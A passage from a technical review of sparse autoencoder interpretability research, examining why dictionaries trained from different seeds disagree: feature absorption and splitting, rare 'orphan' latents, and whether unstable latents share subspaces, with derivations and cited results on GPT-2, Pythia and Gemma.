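To measure how common absorption is, they took the tokens whose first letter the probe classified correctly. They then counted those on which none of the letter's own latents were active and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They found it in every SAE they tested, including those they had trained on two other language models.

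These results compare widths and sparsity levels, so they provide little evidence about the effect of changing the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed.

### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly compared SAEs of different widths in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight L1 SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

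The effect of adding a latent to the smaller SAE depended on its cosine similarity to the nearest latent already there. Below 0.7, the added latent usually reduced the reconstruction error because it carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Above 0.7, it usually increased the error because it duplicated information, so it could only replace its counterparts. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all the latents of this kind cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete as well as coarser.

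Some of the replacement latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the kind of merging that Anders and colleagues saw in their toy model of shapes and colours. With enough latents, an SAE can describe a blue square with a single latent instead of one for blue and one for square.

To test whether latents in a large SAE are combinations, researchers trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

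The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, but absorption could produce much the same result. The dog latent $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ has half its squared length along "animal", which it shares with other animal latents, and half along a direction of its own. A meta-SAE would recover "animal" from it even if the model had a separate feature for dogs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the SAE's latents aren't atomic, but weaker evidence about the model's own features.

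Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. Their appendix also compares SAEs of the same width, where 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, compared with 57% when the width doubled from 768 to 1,536. Paulo and Belrose cite the same-width result as one about seeds, and note that it came from L1 SAEs. Leask and colleagues' matching rule was also more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, since it ignored the encoder and let several latents share a counterpart. These dictionaries still changed a great deal with width and very little between runs of equal width, so evidence that width changes the level of detail does not show that the seed does too.

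### Is absorption why seeds disagree?

EleutherAI's first blog post on the subject suggested that two runs might describe the same concepts at different levels of detail. The rarest latents were the most likely to be orphans, but a significant number of orphans were active more often than the latents that every run shared. EleutherAI took these frequent orphans as evidence of splitting or absorption. If several ways of absorbing concepts have similar losses, runs with different seeds can learn different ones.

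Frequency alone can't show that an orphan came from a split, because two common features that occur together could also leave frequent orphans when their directions rotate. A split should produce latents with clear, narrow meanings, but in the same post the most frequent latents had the lowest interpretability scores, and the lowest-scoring latents also matched worst between seeds. In a study with many more runs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were mostly rare ones that respond to the surface form of the text, so the frequent orphans are probably not typical.

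Some orphans look like products of splitting. Paulo and Belrose give three examples: abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, definite articles in legal language, and abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations. All three could be subdivisions of a broader concept of legal text that the other run divided differently. But Paulo and Belrose picked these examples because they had good explanations and poor matches, so we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are.

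By the time of the paper, Paulo and Belrose had come to doubt that absorption was the main cause. They compared how absorption and agreement respond to the same changes in training:

| Change | Absorption | Expected agreement if absorption were the cause | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger $k$ | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Wider dictionary | Rises | Falls | Falls |

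Only width behaves as expected. The paper says confusingly that absorption increases when "sparsity is decreased". Taken literally, that would mean more absorption at larger $k$, and the argument would fail. But the paper cites an early release of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), and the published version reports less absorption at higher L0. The argument therefore works if "sparsity" means L0.

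A later study at least partly supports the row on training time. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Absorption didn't fall systematically with more data, and the SAEs trained on less data often had less of it, so better matching evidently doesn't require less absorption.

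The trends are still a weak test, because they track how much absorption there is and not whether it differs between runs. If every run absorbed "starts with S" into "short", absorption would be high and agreement perfect. Longer training could increase absorption while bringing the runs closer to the same choices. The L1 design illustrates the gap between the two quantities. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in L1 SAEs than in any other design, yet Paulo and Belrose found their L1 dictionaries more stable than TopK ones. (EleutherAI's post had cited the early release for a result that seems to point the other way, with more splitting in TopK than in L1.)

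Several causes can also act at once. A larger $k$ may reduce absorption but give the directions of co-occurring features more freedom to rotate. If the second effect is bigger, agreement falls even though absorption has decreased. The trend with $k$ can therefore show that another cause outweighs absorption as $k$ changes, but not how many orphans absorption causes at any one setting.

The two sets of trends also come from different models and different parts of the model. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption on the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a model's layers, and drew their main conclusions from Gemma-2-2B. Paulo and Belrose measured most of their trends on the output of a feedforward (MLP) block in Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia 160M for absorption and other metrics that rely on known concepts,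 probably because the smaller model represents things like spelling less well. Paulo and Belrose looked for absorption in their own SAEs and found none, but this is weak evidence either way because, as they warn, the metric had mostly been used on residual-stream SAEs and wasn't tuned for MLP ones.

The geometry is a better reason to doubt that absorption causes most of the orphans. In the table of weights above, full absorption leaves the animal latent's decoder direction unchanged and turns its encoder from $p$ to $p-c$. If one run absorbed "dog" and another absorbed "cat", their animal latents would have a decoder cosine of 1 and an encoder cosine of 0.5. The pair would fail Paulo and Belrose's strict test only because of the encoder. Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated, so such pairs can't be common. When the child is much stronger than the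 parent, as with "short", neither the encoder nor the decoder has to change much, and the latents would still match.

Two runs might also split the same concept into different children. If one run learns a latent for "short" where another learns one for "shelf", the two directions share little beyond a weak "starts with S" component. That would produce orphans with cosines near zero, like many of those that Paulo and Belrose found. Wider dictionaries would have more of these orphans if they learn more narrow concepts of nearly equal value. The trend with $k$ doesn't fit as well, since Chanin and colleagues also found less splitting at higher L0. Splitting is a plausible source of low-cosine orphans, much more so than absorption in the narrow sense.

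### The missing comparison between seeds

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have measured absorption, or the level of detail of individual concepts, seed by seed at a fixed width. Ghosh and colleagues measured absorption and matching in the same SAEs, but they varied the amount of data and compared everything with one reference.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, came close to testing this. He trained four variants of a nested SAE design on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each and ran most of the SAEBench metrics on them. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one fault and isn't meant as a general measure of quality. One metric he included trains a classifier on the single latent that best detects a concept, which should work less well if an SAE has split the concept. On the standard version of this test, a different variant scored best for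 each of the three seeds. This may be because the seed changes how SAEs divide concepts, but the test is also noisy when repeated on the same SAE. The trained SAEs are public, so other researchers could run the absorption metric on them and compare which tokens each general latent misses.

Two other studies hint that runs with different seeds can differ in level of detail. One of them, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), reports that only 20% of decoder directions could be fit well with a single direction from another run. The rest needed a combination of directions or had no good fit. Such combinations would be needed if one run had split a concept, but also if it had rotated a pair of co-occurring features.

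Suvorikova and colleagues give a more specific example from a very small language model trained on children's stories. Two runs each had a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method distributes each latent's activation energy (its average squared activation) among its counterparts in the other run. It assigned 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second latent's energy. The second latent might cover family words in general and the first only some of them. But the percentages also imply that the second latent had about 1.8 times the first's share of the energy, which could happen if both represented the same concept and the second activated more strongly. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to check whether the second latent is active on family words where the first is inactive.

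## Are rare features that only one run finds real?

If one run learns a latent for "short" and another learns one for "shelf", each orphan may accurately represent a feature that the other run's dictionary had no room for. If chance decides which rare features each run learns, most orphans should be rare latents with clear meanings, and further runs should eventually find them again.

### Frequent features get latents first

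An SAE with too few latents for every feature does best by learning the most frequent and strongest ones, and chance can decide which features near the cut-off it learns. Frequent features also have an advantage during training, because a latent's weights change mainly on inputs where it is active. A feature present on one token in ten thousand provides a hundred times as many such inputs as one present on one token in a million.

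Song and colleagues tested how an SAE divides its latents, using synthetic data with 800 features in ten groups of 80. Each data point combined features from a single group. The second group came up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. (Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar curve, known as Zipf's law.) The SAE had only 80 latents for all 800 features. If $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$, the number of latents that went to it was roughly

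$$D_i\approx 80\cdot\frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}},\qquad \beta\approx1.34$$

The exponent ranged from about 1.26 to 1.46 when the frequency curve was made flatter or steeper, and the preprint reported about 1.4. Because the exponent is greater than 1, common groups get more than a proportional share of the latents. By this formula, the most common group has 36 latents, while the rarest, which appears a tenth as often, has fewer than two.

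Even the most common group had fewer than half as many latents as features, and the SAE recovered the true directions less well in the rarer groups. That is a problem for the lottery explanation, because a shortage of latents can make runs disagree in two ways. Each run may accurately learn a different selection of rare features, in which case an orphan is a real feature. Or each run may learn blurred latents that respond to several rare features at once, and then an orphan is partly an accident of the run. The poorer recovery in the rarer groups suggests that at least some blurring happened here.

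In a larger test, with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, the similarity between matched latents from two runs rose with their frequency. Every feature was deliberately built into the data, so rare latents can match poorly even when the data contain plenty of real structure.

### Rarity explains only part of the disagreement

The same trend appears in a language model. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK runs on Pythia 160M and grouped the pairs by how often they were active. The last column below shows each group's contribution to the total gap between the observed cosines and 1, a perfect match.

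| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 2% |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 24% |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 59% |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 14% |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 | under 1% |

The rarest latents match worst, but there are too few of them to affect the overall mean much. If all the latents in the first three rows matched as well as those in the fourth, the mean would rise from 0.83 to 0.89, closing only a third of the gap.

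Rare latents can also recur. The cosines in the second row have a standard deviation of 0.295, about what we would expect if two-thirds of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.3. Most latents in that row probably have a close counterpart.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compared unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, with stable ones, which reappeared in at least 95%. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and the stable ones on 0.44%. A rate of 0.18% is 1,800 activations per million tokens, which would put a latent in the fourth row of the table. A few very active latents can raise an average, but the difference between the two groups is still modest. A shortage of room for rare features also can't explain the frequently active orphans that Paulo and Belrose found.

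A lack of examples is unlikely to be the main reason that runs disagree about rare features, though a lack of room in the dictionary could still be. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. By 10 billion tokens, even a feature present on only one token in a million has occurred 10,000 times.

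### What do the orphans respond to?

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of every latent in two of their runs. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to distinguish 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that didn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8.

Latents that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, and most poorly matched latents had low or middling scores. But a sizeable fraction of the latents found in only one run scored well. For example, the latent for abbreviated country names in court citations scored 0.87, although its similarity to its partner was only 0.10. A high score shows that a latent follows a pattern someone can put into words, but not that the model uses the pattern. Latents from SAEs trained on a model with random weights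 can score well too.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 give a better idea of what such patterns look like. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words beginning with "wr", "Tor" or "Tro". English has many such word beginnings, and many are about equally common, so chance could decide which ones a run finds.

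Other unstable latents seem to respond to a mix of unrelated patterns. One responded to words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of", and another to words starting with "wa", "por" or "po". The explaining model may have missed what these fragments have in common, but a latent that had merged several rare features would look the same. Gerasimov and colleagues listed only latents with fairly good explanation scores, so mixed latents may be more common than their list suggests.

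### How many rare features would there have to be?

Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, which allows a rough test of the lottery. On average, 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight, far more than would be expected if every latent had the same chance of recurring.

With 32,768 latents, 35% is about 11,500. Suppose these are drawn from a fixed list of rare features, and each run has at most a 5% chance of learning any one of them. For a run to learn 11,500, the list needs at least $0.35 \times 32{,}768/0.05$ entries, or about 229,000.

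Dropping the 5% limit doesn't make the list any shorter. If each run learns a feature with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a given run learns it and the other eight don't is

$$p\,(1-p)^8$$

This is largest at $p=1/9$, where it equals 0.0433, so each feature on the list adds at most 0.0433 to the expected number of latents unique to a given run. Reaching 11,500 such latents takes at least 265,000 features, about eight times the number of latents in the dictionary.

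A list that long isn't absurd, since Pythia's vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens and there are far more combinations of tokens. But the features on the list can't all be close to the cut-off. Suppose frequency falls with rank to the power 1.5, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, and the list begins just after the 21,300 or so latents that recur. The last feature on the list would then be about 50 times rarer than the first. Features that differ this much in value aren't nearly tied, so runs should learn the first far more often than the last.

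A more realistic lottery lets the chance decline gradually. Suppose every run learns the $r_0$ most valuable features, and learns the feature at any lower rank $r$ with probability $(r_0/r)^\gamma$. The share of latents that two runs have in common is then

$$\frac{2(\gamma-1)}{2\gamma-1}$$

This equals 42% when $\gamma$ is about 1.36. At that value, 37% of a run's latents would be missing from eight other runs, close to the 35% that Paulo and Belrose observed. A lottery with one adjustable number can therefore reproduce both results.

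To do so, the model needs an enormous supply of features. About 13% of each dictionary would represent features ranked below the first million. The model also implies that dictionaries of any width agree equally well, because $r_0$ drops out of the formula, whereas Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider dictionaries. The close fit doesn't show that the orphans are real features, because anything that made some latents recur reliably and others almost never could produce similar numbers.

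### Do more runs keep finding new latents?

If there is a fixed list of features, pooling enough runs should find all of them. Paulo and Belrose's results show how fast such a pool grows, because the latents of one run that are missing from eight others are the ones a ninth run would add. The second run adds about 19,000 latents, 58% of its total, and the ninth still adds about 11,500.

Paulo and Belrose found that a power law plus a constant described this decline significantly better than a power law alone. Taken literally, the constant means that every new run would have some latents that match none from earlier runs, however many there were. Noise or directions that are free to rotate could produce that, but a fixed list can't. But nine runs are too few to tell a constant from a slow decline. In the gradual lottery above, about 20% of the latents in the 96th run would still be new.

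The pool grows much more slowly in GPT-2 than in Pythia, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule that ignores the encoder. Their latents had an average reappearance probability of about 0.75, so a second run adds about a quarter of its 16,384 latents, or 4,100. Only 8% to 10% of latents were unstable in their 96 runs, so the last run can add at most about 1,600. Growth has slowed a lot by then, but it may not have stopped.

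Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the reconstructions from up to eight runs that differed only in their initial weights. This is equivalent to joining the runs' dictionaries into one and dividing every activation by the number of runs. Most of their measures began to level off by the eighth run.

Reconstruction error would level off even if the eight runs had missed many features, so this doesn't show that they find nearly everything. Averaging $J$ independent runs leaves the error they all share, plus $1/J$ of the part that varies with the seed, so eight runs remove seven-eighths of the varying part. A feature that only one of the eight runs learned also enters the average at an eighth of its proper strength, so averaging makes little use of such features.

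Their stability score is more informative about coverage. For each latent, they take the highest cosine similarity with any latent from the other repetitions of the experiment, then average over latents. They repeated each experiment five times, so a latent from a single SAE is compared with latents from four other runs, while a latent from a pool of eight is compared with latents from 32.

| Model | Best match among 4 runs | Best match among 32 runs |
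|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (a one-layer model) | 0.705 | 0.745 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.677 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.581 | 0.633 |

Searching eight times as many runs raises the average cosine by only about 0.05. If latents with a counterpart have a cosine of 0.95 and the others have 0.3, the share of Pythia latents without one falls from 42% to 34%. By that estimate, most latents missing from four runs were also missing from 32. Either there are very many rare features, or many of these latents don't correspond to anything another run could find. Some may be dead latents that never moved far from their random starting directions.

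### Testing a latent that only one run has found

A researcher could test a feature that only one run finds against labels that weren't used to train or explain it. Gadgil and colleagues did something similar for whole dictionaries. For each concept, they chose the single latent that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, then measured how well that latent classified new texts. On Gemma-2-2B, pooling eight runs raised accuracy on Amazon review sentiment from 0.80 to 0.88, with smaller gains for programming languages, news topics and human languages.

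These gains don't show that the runs had found different concepts, because the best of eight imperfect copies of the same concept will usually beat a single copy. On the smaller Pythia 70M, a classifier using the top five latents did worse with the pooled dictionary than with a single run's dictionary (0.78 against 0.85 for news topics), probably because the five were near-copies of one another. Sentiment and news topics are also common concepts, so rarity should hardly matter for them.

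Word fragments would make a better test, because a simple rule can label them. One would first select the orphans, then check on new text whether the latent for "wr" is active on words that begin with those letters. If the second run, which lacks this latent, has missed the feature, its reconstruction errors on those words should point along the orphan's direction. Adding the orphan to its dictionary should also reduce those errors, as adding new latents did when Leask and colleagues stitched together SAEs of different widths. If the errors don't shrink, the second run probably represents the same information with different latents.

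Causal tests show whether the model uses the direction. The simplest test removes the latent's contribution where it is active and compares the change in the model's predictions with the change from removing a random direction of the same size. Averaging over all text would make any rare feature look unimportant, because a latent active on ten tokens per million can't change the average loss much, even if it determines the prediction on all ten. But rarity may not be the only reason for weak effects, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found weak effects for unstable latents after masking four times as many to compensate.

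The same researchers found a hint that such latents are still useful for reconstruction. They built an SAE from the pooled latents most likely to recur, then trained it briefly. Some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which is hard to explain if those directions only add noise.

Another check is to train a wider SAE. If an orphan was missing from other runs only because their dictionaries had too few latents, a dictionary several times as wide should contain it. Any larger set of latents has more chances of a match, so the control is an equal number of latents taken from extra runs at the original width. The wide SAE should recover more of the orphans than this control does.

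Existing results on width are mixed. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues saw the share of unstable latents fall from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, as one would expect if extra latents helped. In layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the share rose from 6% to 47%. These figures measure how well wide SAEs agree with each other, not whether they recover the orphans of narrower ones.

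The wide SAE also has to be well trained. Gadgil and colleagues trained a much wider SAE on Pythia 160M for comparison with their pooled dictionary. Its latents had an average cosine of only 0.20 with their nearest counterparts in other runs, compared with about 0.15 for the nearest of many thousands of random directions. An orphan's absence from such a dictionary would be very weak evidence that the orphan isn't real. Even a well-trained wide SAE might lack the orphan because it had split the concept into narrower ones, so finding a close match would be more informative than failing to find one.

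## Do unmatched latents from different runs span the same subspace?

Two runs can learn latents for a pair of co-occurring features that don't match individually but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. Their evidence compares whole groups of latents, so evaluating it first requires a measure of the overlap between groups and an estimate of how much overlap to expect by chance.

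### Measuring overlap

The subspace spanned by a group of latents is the set of all weighted sums of their decoder directions. The standard way to compare two subspaces is by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each new line must be perpendicular to the first line chosen in its subspace. This continues until there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The floor and a wall of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share the line where they meet and are otherwise perpendicular.

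To calculate the angles, let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, with dimensions $p$ and $q$. The singular values of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. A common overlap score is the average squared cosine:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{\min(p,q)}\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i$$

The floor and the wall score 0.5, which is less than the 0.67 that two random planes in a room score on average. In $d$ dimensions, random subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ have an expected score of $\max(p,q)/d$, so what a score means depends on $p$, $q$ and $d$. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.51 between four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, where chance is 0.0008. Between two 400-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, 0.51 would be slightly below chance.

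Large groups of latents raise a further problem. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents number about 1,600 per run, in a space of 768 dimensions. So many directions will almost always span the whole space, which makes it trivially true that two such groups span the same subspace. What can differ is where the directions concentrate. Singular value decomposition finds this by choosing perpendicular directions in order of how much of the group's total squared length lies along them. One can then take the $r$ leading directions from run $a$ and ask how much of the group $X_s$ from run $s$ they capture:

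$$C_{a\to s}(r)=\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert^2}$$

Here $P_a(r)$ projects onto the $r$ leading directions. A random subspace of the same size would capture $r/d$ on average.

### Older cases of shared subspaces

Signal-processing researchers have long studied problems where the data determine subspaces but not the directions inside them. In independent subspace analysis, which *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* sets out, several hidden sources, each with more than one dimension, combine linearly into the observed data. The sources are independent of one another, but the coordinates within a source need not be. Mixing the coordinates of one source leaves it independent of the others, so the original coordinates can't be recovered from the data. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* states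 that after a standard rescaling of the data, only the order of the sources and a rotation within each subspace remain undetermined. If every source has one dimension, the problem reduces to ordinary independent component analysis.

The theory shows that such ambiguity is possible, but it doesn't cover SAEs. It assumes there are no more hidden dimensions than observed ones, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries have 21 latents per dimension.

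In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) proposed something similar for neurons. They trained four image-recognition networks from different starting weights and matched neurons by how their activity correlated across images. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and in the fourth layer 92% had none. They concluded that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but different directions within them. Their evidence came from the first two layers, where a few neurons in one network could predict a neuron in another almost as well as the whole layer could. In the next three layers, prediction was poor even from the whole layer.

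Three years later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) applied a stricter test in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They counted two groups of neurons as matching only if each neuron's responses were close to a weighted sum of the other group's responses. Almost all the convolutional layers they tested showed very low similarity.

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model are easier to compare than two networks, because their decoder directions lie in the same space and any structure in the model is the same for both. Two networks have different internal coordinates, so researchers can compare them only through their responses to inputs.

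### The latents that almost never recur

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. The runs used the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. A latent is unstable if it has a match in at most four of the 95 other runs (the 5% cut-off) and stable if it has a match in at least 91 (the 95% cut-off).

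By this definition, 9.8% of latents were unstable and 52% were stable, though another table in the paper gives 8.0% and 45% for what appears to be the same setup. The rest form an intermediate group that recurs in some runs but not others. A quarter of one run's latents have no match in a second run, and only three or four in ten of these are unstable. Most of the others must come from the intermediate group, which the subspace analysis leaves out.

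Unstable latents contribute little to the SAE's reconstructions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents, or four times as many unstable ones, and measured the loss in explained variance. They also fed the resulting reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Explained variance and next-token prediction both got far worse when they removed stable latents. Stable latents are active only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so removing four times as many unstable latents more than makes up for the difference in frequency. It doesn't make up for differences in activation strength, and the stable latents include more that activate very strongly.

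About 1,600 unstable latents are each active on 0.18% of tokens, so together they account for only about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token. Stable latents account for about 38.

Unstable latents respond to word fragments so often that GPT-5 could distinguish them from stable latents with 88% accuracy using only short written explanations. This tendency weakens quickly as latents become slightly more reproducible. Among latents that recurred in 5% to 10% of runs, only 21% of explanations contained the word "substring", about half the share for unstable latents. Explanations for stable latents were also 4.5 times as likely to achieve a perfect score as those for unstable latents.

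### Evidence for a shared region

Three measurements suggest that unstable latents collect in the same part of the space in every run.

One is effective rank, which describes how evenly a set of directions spreads out. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the set and $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, it is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr)$$

Effective rank equals 1 if all the directions lie along one line, and 768 if they spread evenly over GPT-2's dimensions. Using equal numbers of latents for each set, Gerasimov and colleagues found an effective rank of 0.65 times the full dimension for unstable latents, 0.59 for those that recurred in at most 1% of runs, and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable latents. A finite set of random directions also falls short of the full dimension, and 768 of them would have a ratio of about 0.80. The unstable latents are therefore more concentrated than the stable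 ones, but they still spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions. Their lower rank doesn't mean that the other dimensions are empty.

They also trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on another run as on the run it was trained on, with F1 scores of about 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the cut-off for "unstable". Labelling every latent unstable would give an F1 score below 0.2.

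The main evidence is that the leading directions of one run's unstable latents captured nearly as large a share of a second run's unstable latents as the second run's own leading directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable latents from different runs lie in the same region but point in different directions within it.

### How much of this would chance produce?

A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a random vector's squared length, so a high captured share is weak evidence by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues' appendices define the measure for the GPT-2 dictionaries and list the effective ranks, but they include a random baseline only for synthetic data.

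The comparison with each run's own leading directions gives some protection against chance overlap. Suppose two runs each had 1,600 unrelated random directions in 768 dimensions. The 461 leading directions of the first set would capture about 86% of that set but only 60% of the second, because singular value decomposition picks out the directions where the first set happens to be most crowded. If the two curves for real dictionaries lie close together, as the paper reports, this simple kind of chance can't explain the overlap.

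A fairer score would subtract chance from both sides:

$$\frac{C_{a\to s}(r)-r/d}{C_{s\to s}(r)-r/d}$$

The corrected score is 0 for unrelated random sets and 1 when another run's leading directions do as well as the run's own. If $r$ is 60% of the full number of dimensions, capturing 85% across runs and 95% within a run gives a corrected score of only 0.71, even though the raw percentages suggest near-perfect transfer. Neuroscientists use a similar ratio without the subtraction, and *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* warns that this ratio always equals 1 when $r$ equals the full number of dimensions.

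### Could shared covariance explain the overlap?

Unmatched latents from different runs could share a subspace more than random directions would, even if they represented nothing, because every run trains on the same activations, and these vary much more in some directions than in others. If this caused each run's meaningless latents to have 90% of their squared length in the same 384 dimensions, the 384 leading directions from one run would capture about 90% of the squared length of another run's meaningless latents, compared with 50% by chance.

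A stronger baseline would draw random directions with the same uneven spread. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* did this for brain recordings, sampling 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recorded neurons. For SAEs, one could also test whether the leading directions of one run's unstable latents capture another run's stable and unstable latents equally well. If they did, the overlap would not depend on the latents being unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues' plot does not test this, because it only compares unstable latents with unstable ones and stable with stable.

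The other two measurements are more helpful here. Unstable latents have a lower effective rank than stable ones, and the classifier separates the two in a run it wasn't trained on, so the region that unstable latents occupy is at least partly specific to them. But the classifier can't show that they share a subspace, because it only compares a fixed weighted sum of a latent's coordinates with a threshold. It could work even if unstable latents in every run just pointed slightly towards one common direction.

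Unstable latents can also occupy a region of their own without being alternative descriptions of the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents may lie where errors add little to the training loss. When they changed the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, the unstable share fell, though explained variance also fell substantially. If training hardly constrains some directions, poorly determined latents from every run may end up there and so overlap between runs.

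Large subspaces pose a further difficulty, because we learn very little from two latents sharing 500 dimensions, compared with sharing a plane. If two runs each had 1,600 latents pointing in random directions within the same 500-dimensional subspace, a typical latent would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its closest counterpart in the other run.

Free rotation would also predict many shared subspaces that are much smaller, each with a few latents. Latents can rotate this way only if they are active together, and only about three unstable latents are active on a typical token. Pooling all the unstable latents into one set would hide these small subspaces.

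### A synthetic model with a shared plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary to show that shared subspaces can produce unstable latents. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained TopK SAEs on these data from several seeds. The 80 generic features recurred in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. However, the latents assigned to these 20 features spanned subspaces that overlapped between runs more than random subspaces would.

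The result supports the general idea, but rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If each run had placed 20 latents in the plane at random angles, more than 99% would have a match in another run at the usual threshold of 0.7, or about 45 degrees. The reappearance probability was 0.25, so most of the latents must have pointed well out of the plane or gone unused. An SAE needs only three or four latents to reconstruct everything in a plane, so the rest may have been largely unnecessary. The earlier result for circles agrees with this, since rotating a set of latents there produced few orphans.

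Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to recover the 20 true features. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, then added that latent's direction back to the part of the input that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

$$h-\hat h+\hat g\approx g$$

Here $h$ is the input, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, $\hat g$ the unstable latent's direction and $g$ the true feature. If the SAE has learned the other features correctly, the results cluster around the true features. Replacing the unstable directions with the centres of these clusters brought them substantially closer to the true features. The true directions were therefore still present in the data even though no latent had captured them. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, and it didn't improve explained variance after the encoder was retrained.

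In the synthetic model, shared low-rank structure is enough to make latents unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. They add that which latents count as stable depends on the matching threshold and the 5% cut-off, although the main patterns hold under reasonable changes to both.

### Tests on smaller groups

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) looked for shared subspaces around individual latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They studied five latents that recurred poorly across runs but responded to known biological patterns. Four were active at sites where a protein binds zinc, and the fifth responded to the amino acid histidine within a short sequence found in many enzymes.

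Jedryszek and Crook found no evidence that the five latents share a subspace across runs when grouped by correlated activity. For each latent, they grouped the latents in each run whose activity correlated best with it, up to eight per run, then compared the subspaces these groups span. The average overlap was 0.13, compared with about 0.02 expected for random groups of eight in this 384-dimensional space. That difference is not enough to show sharing, because latents with no recognisable pattern scored at least as high as the five. Latents for single amino acids scored 0.36 by the same method.

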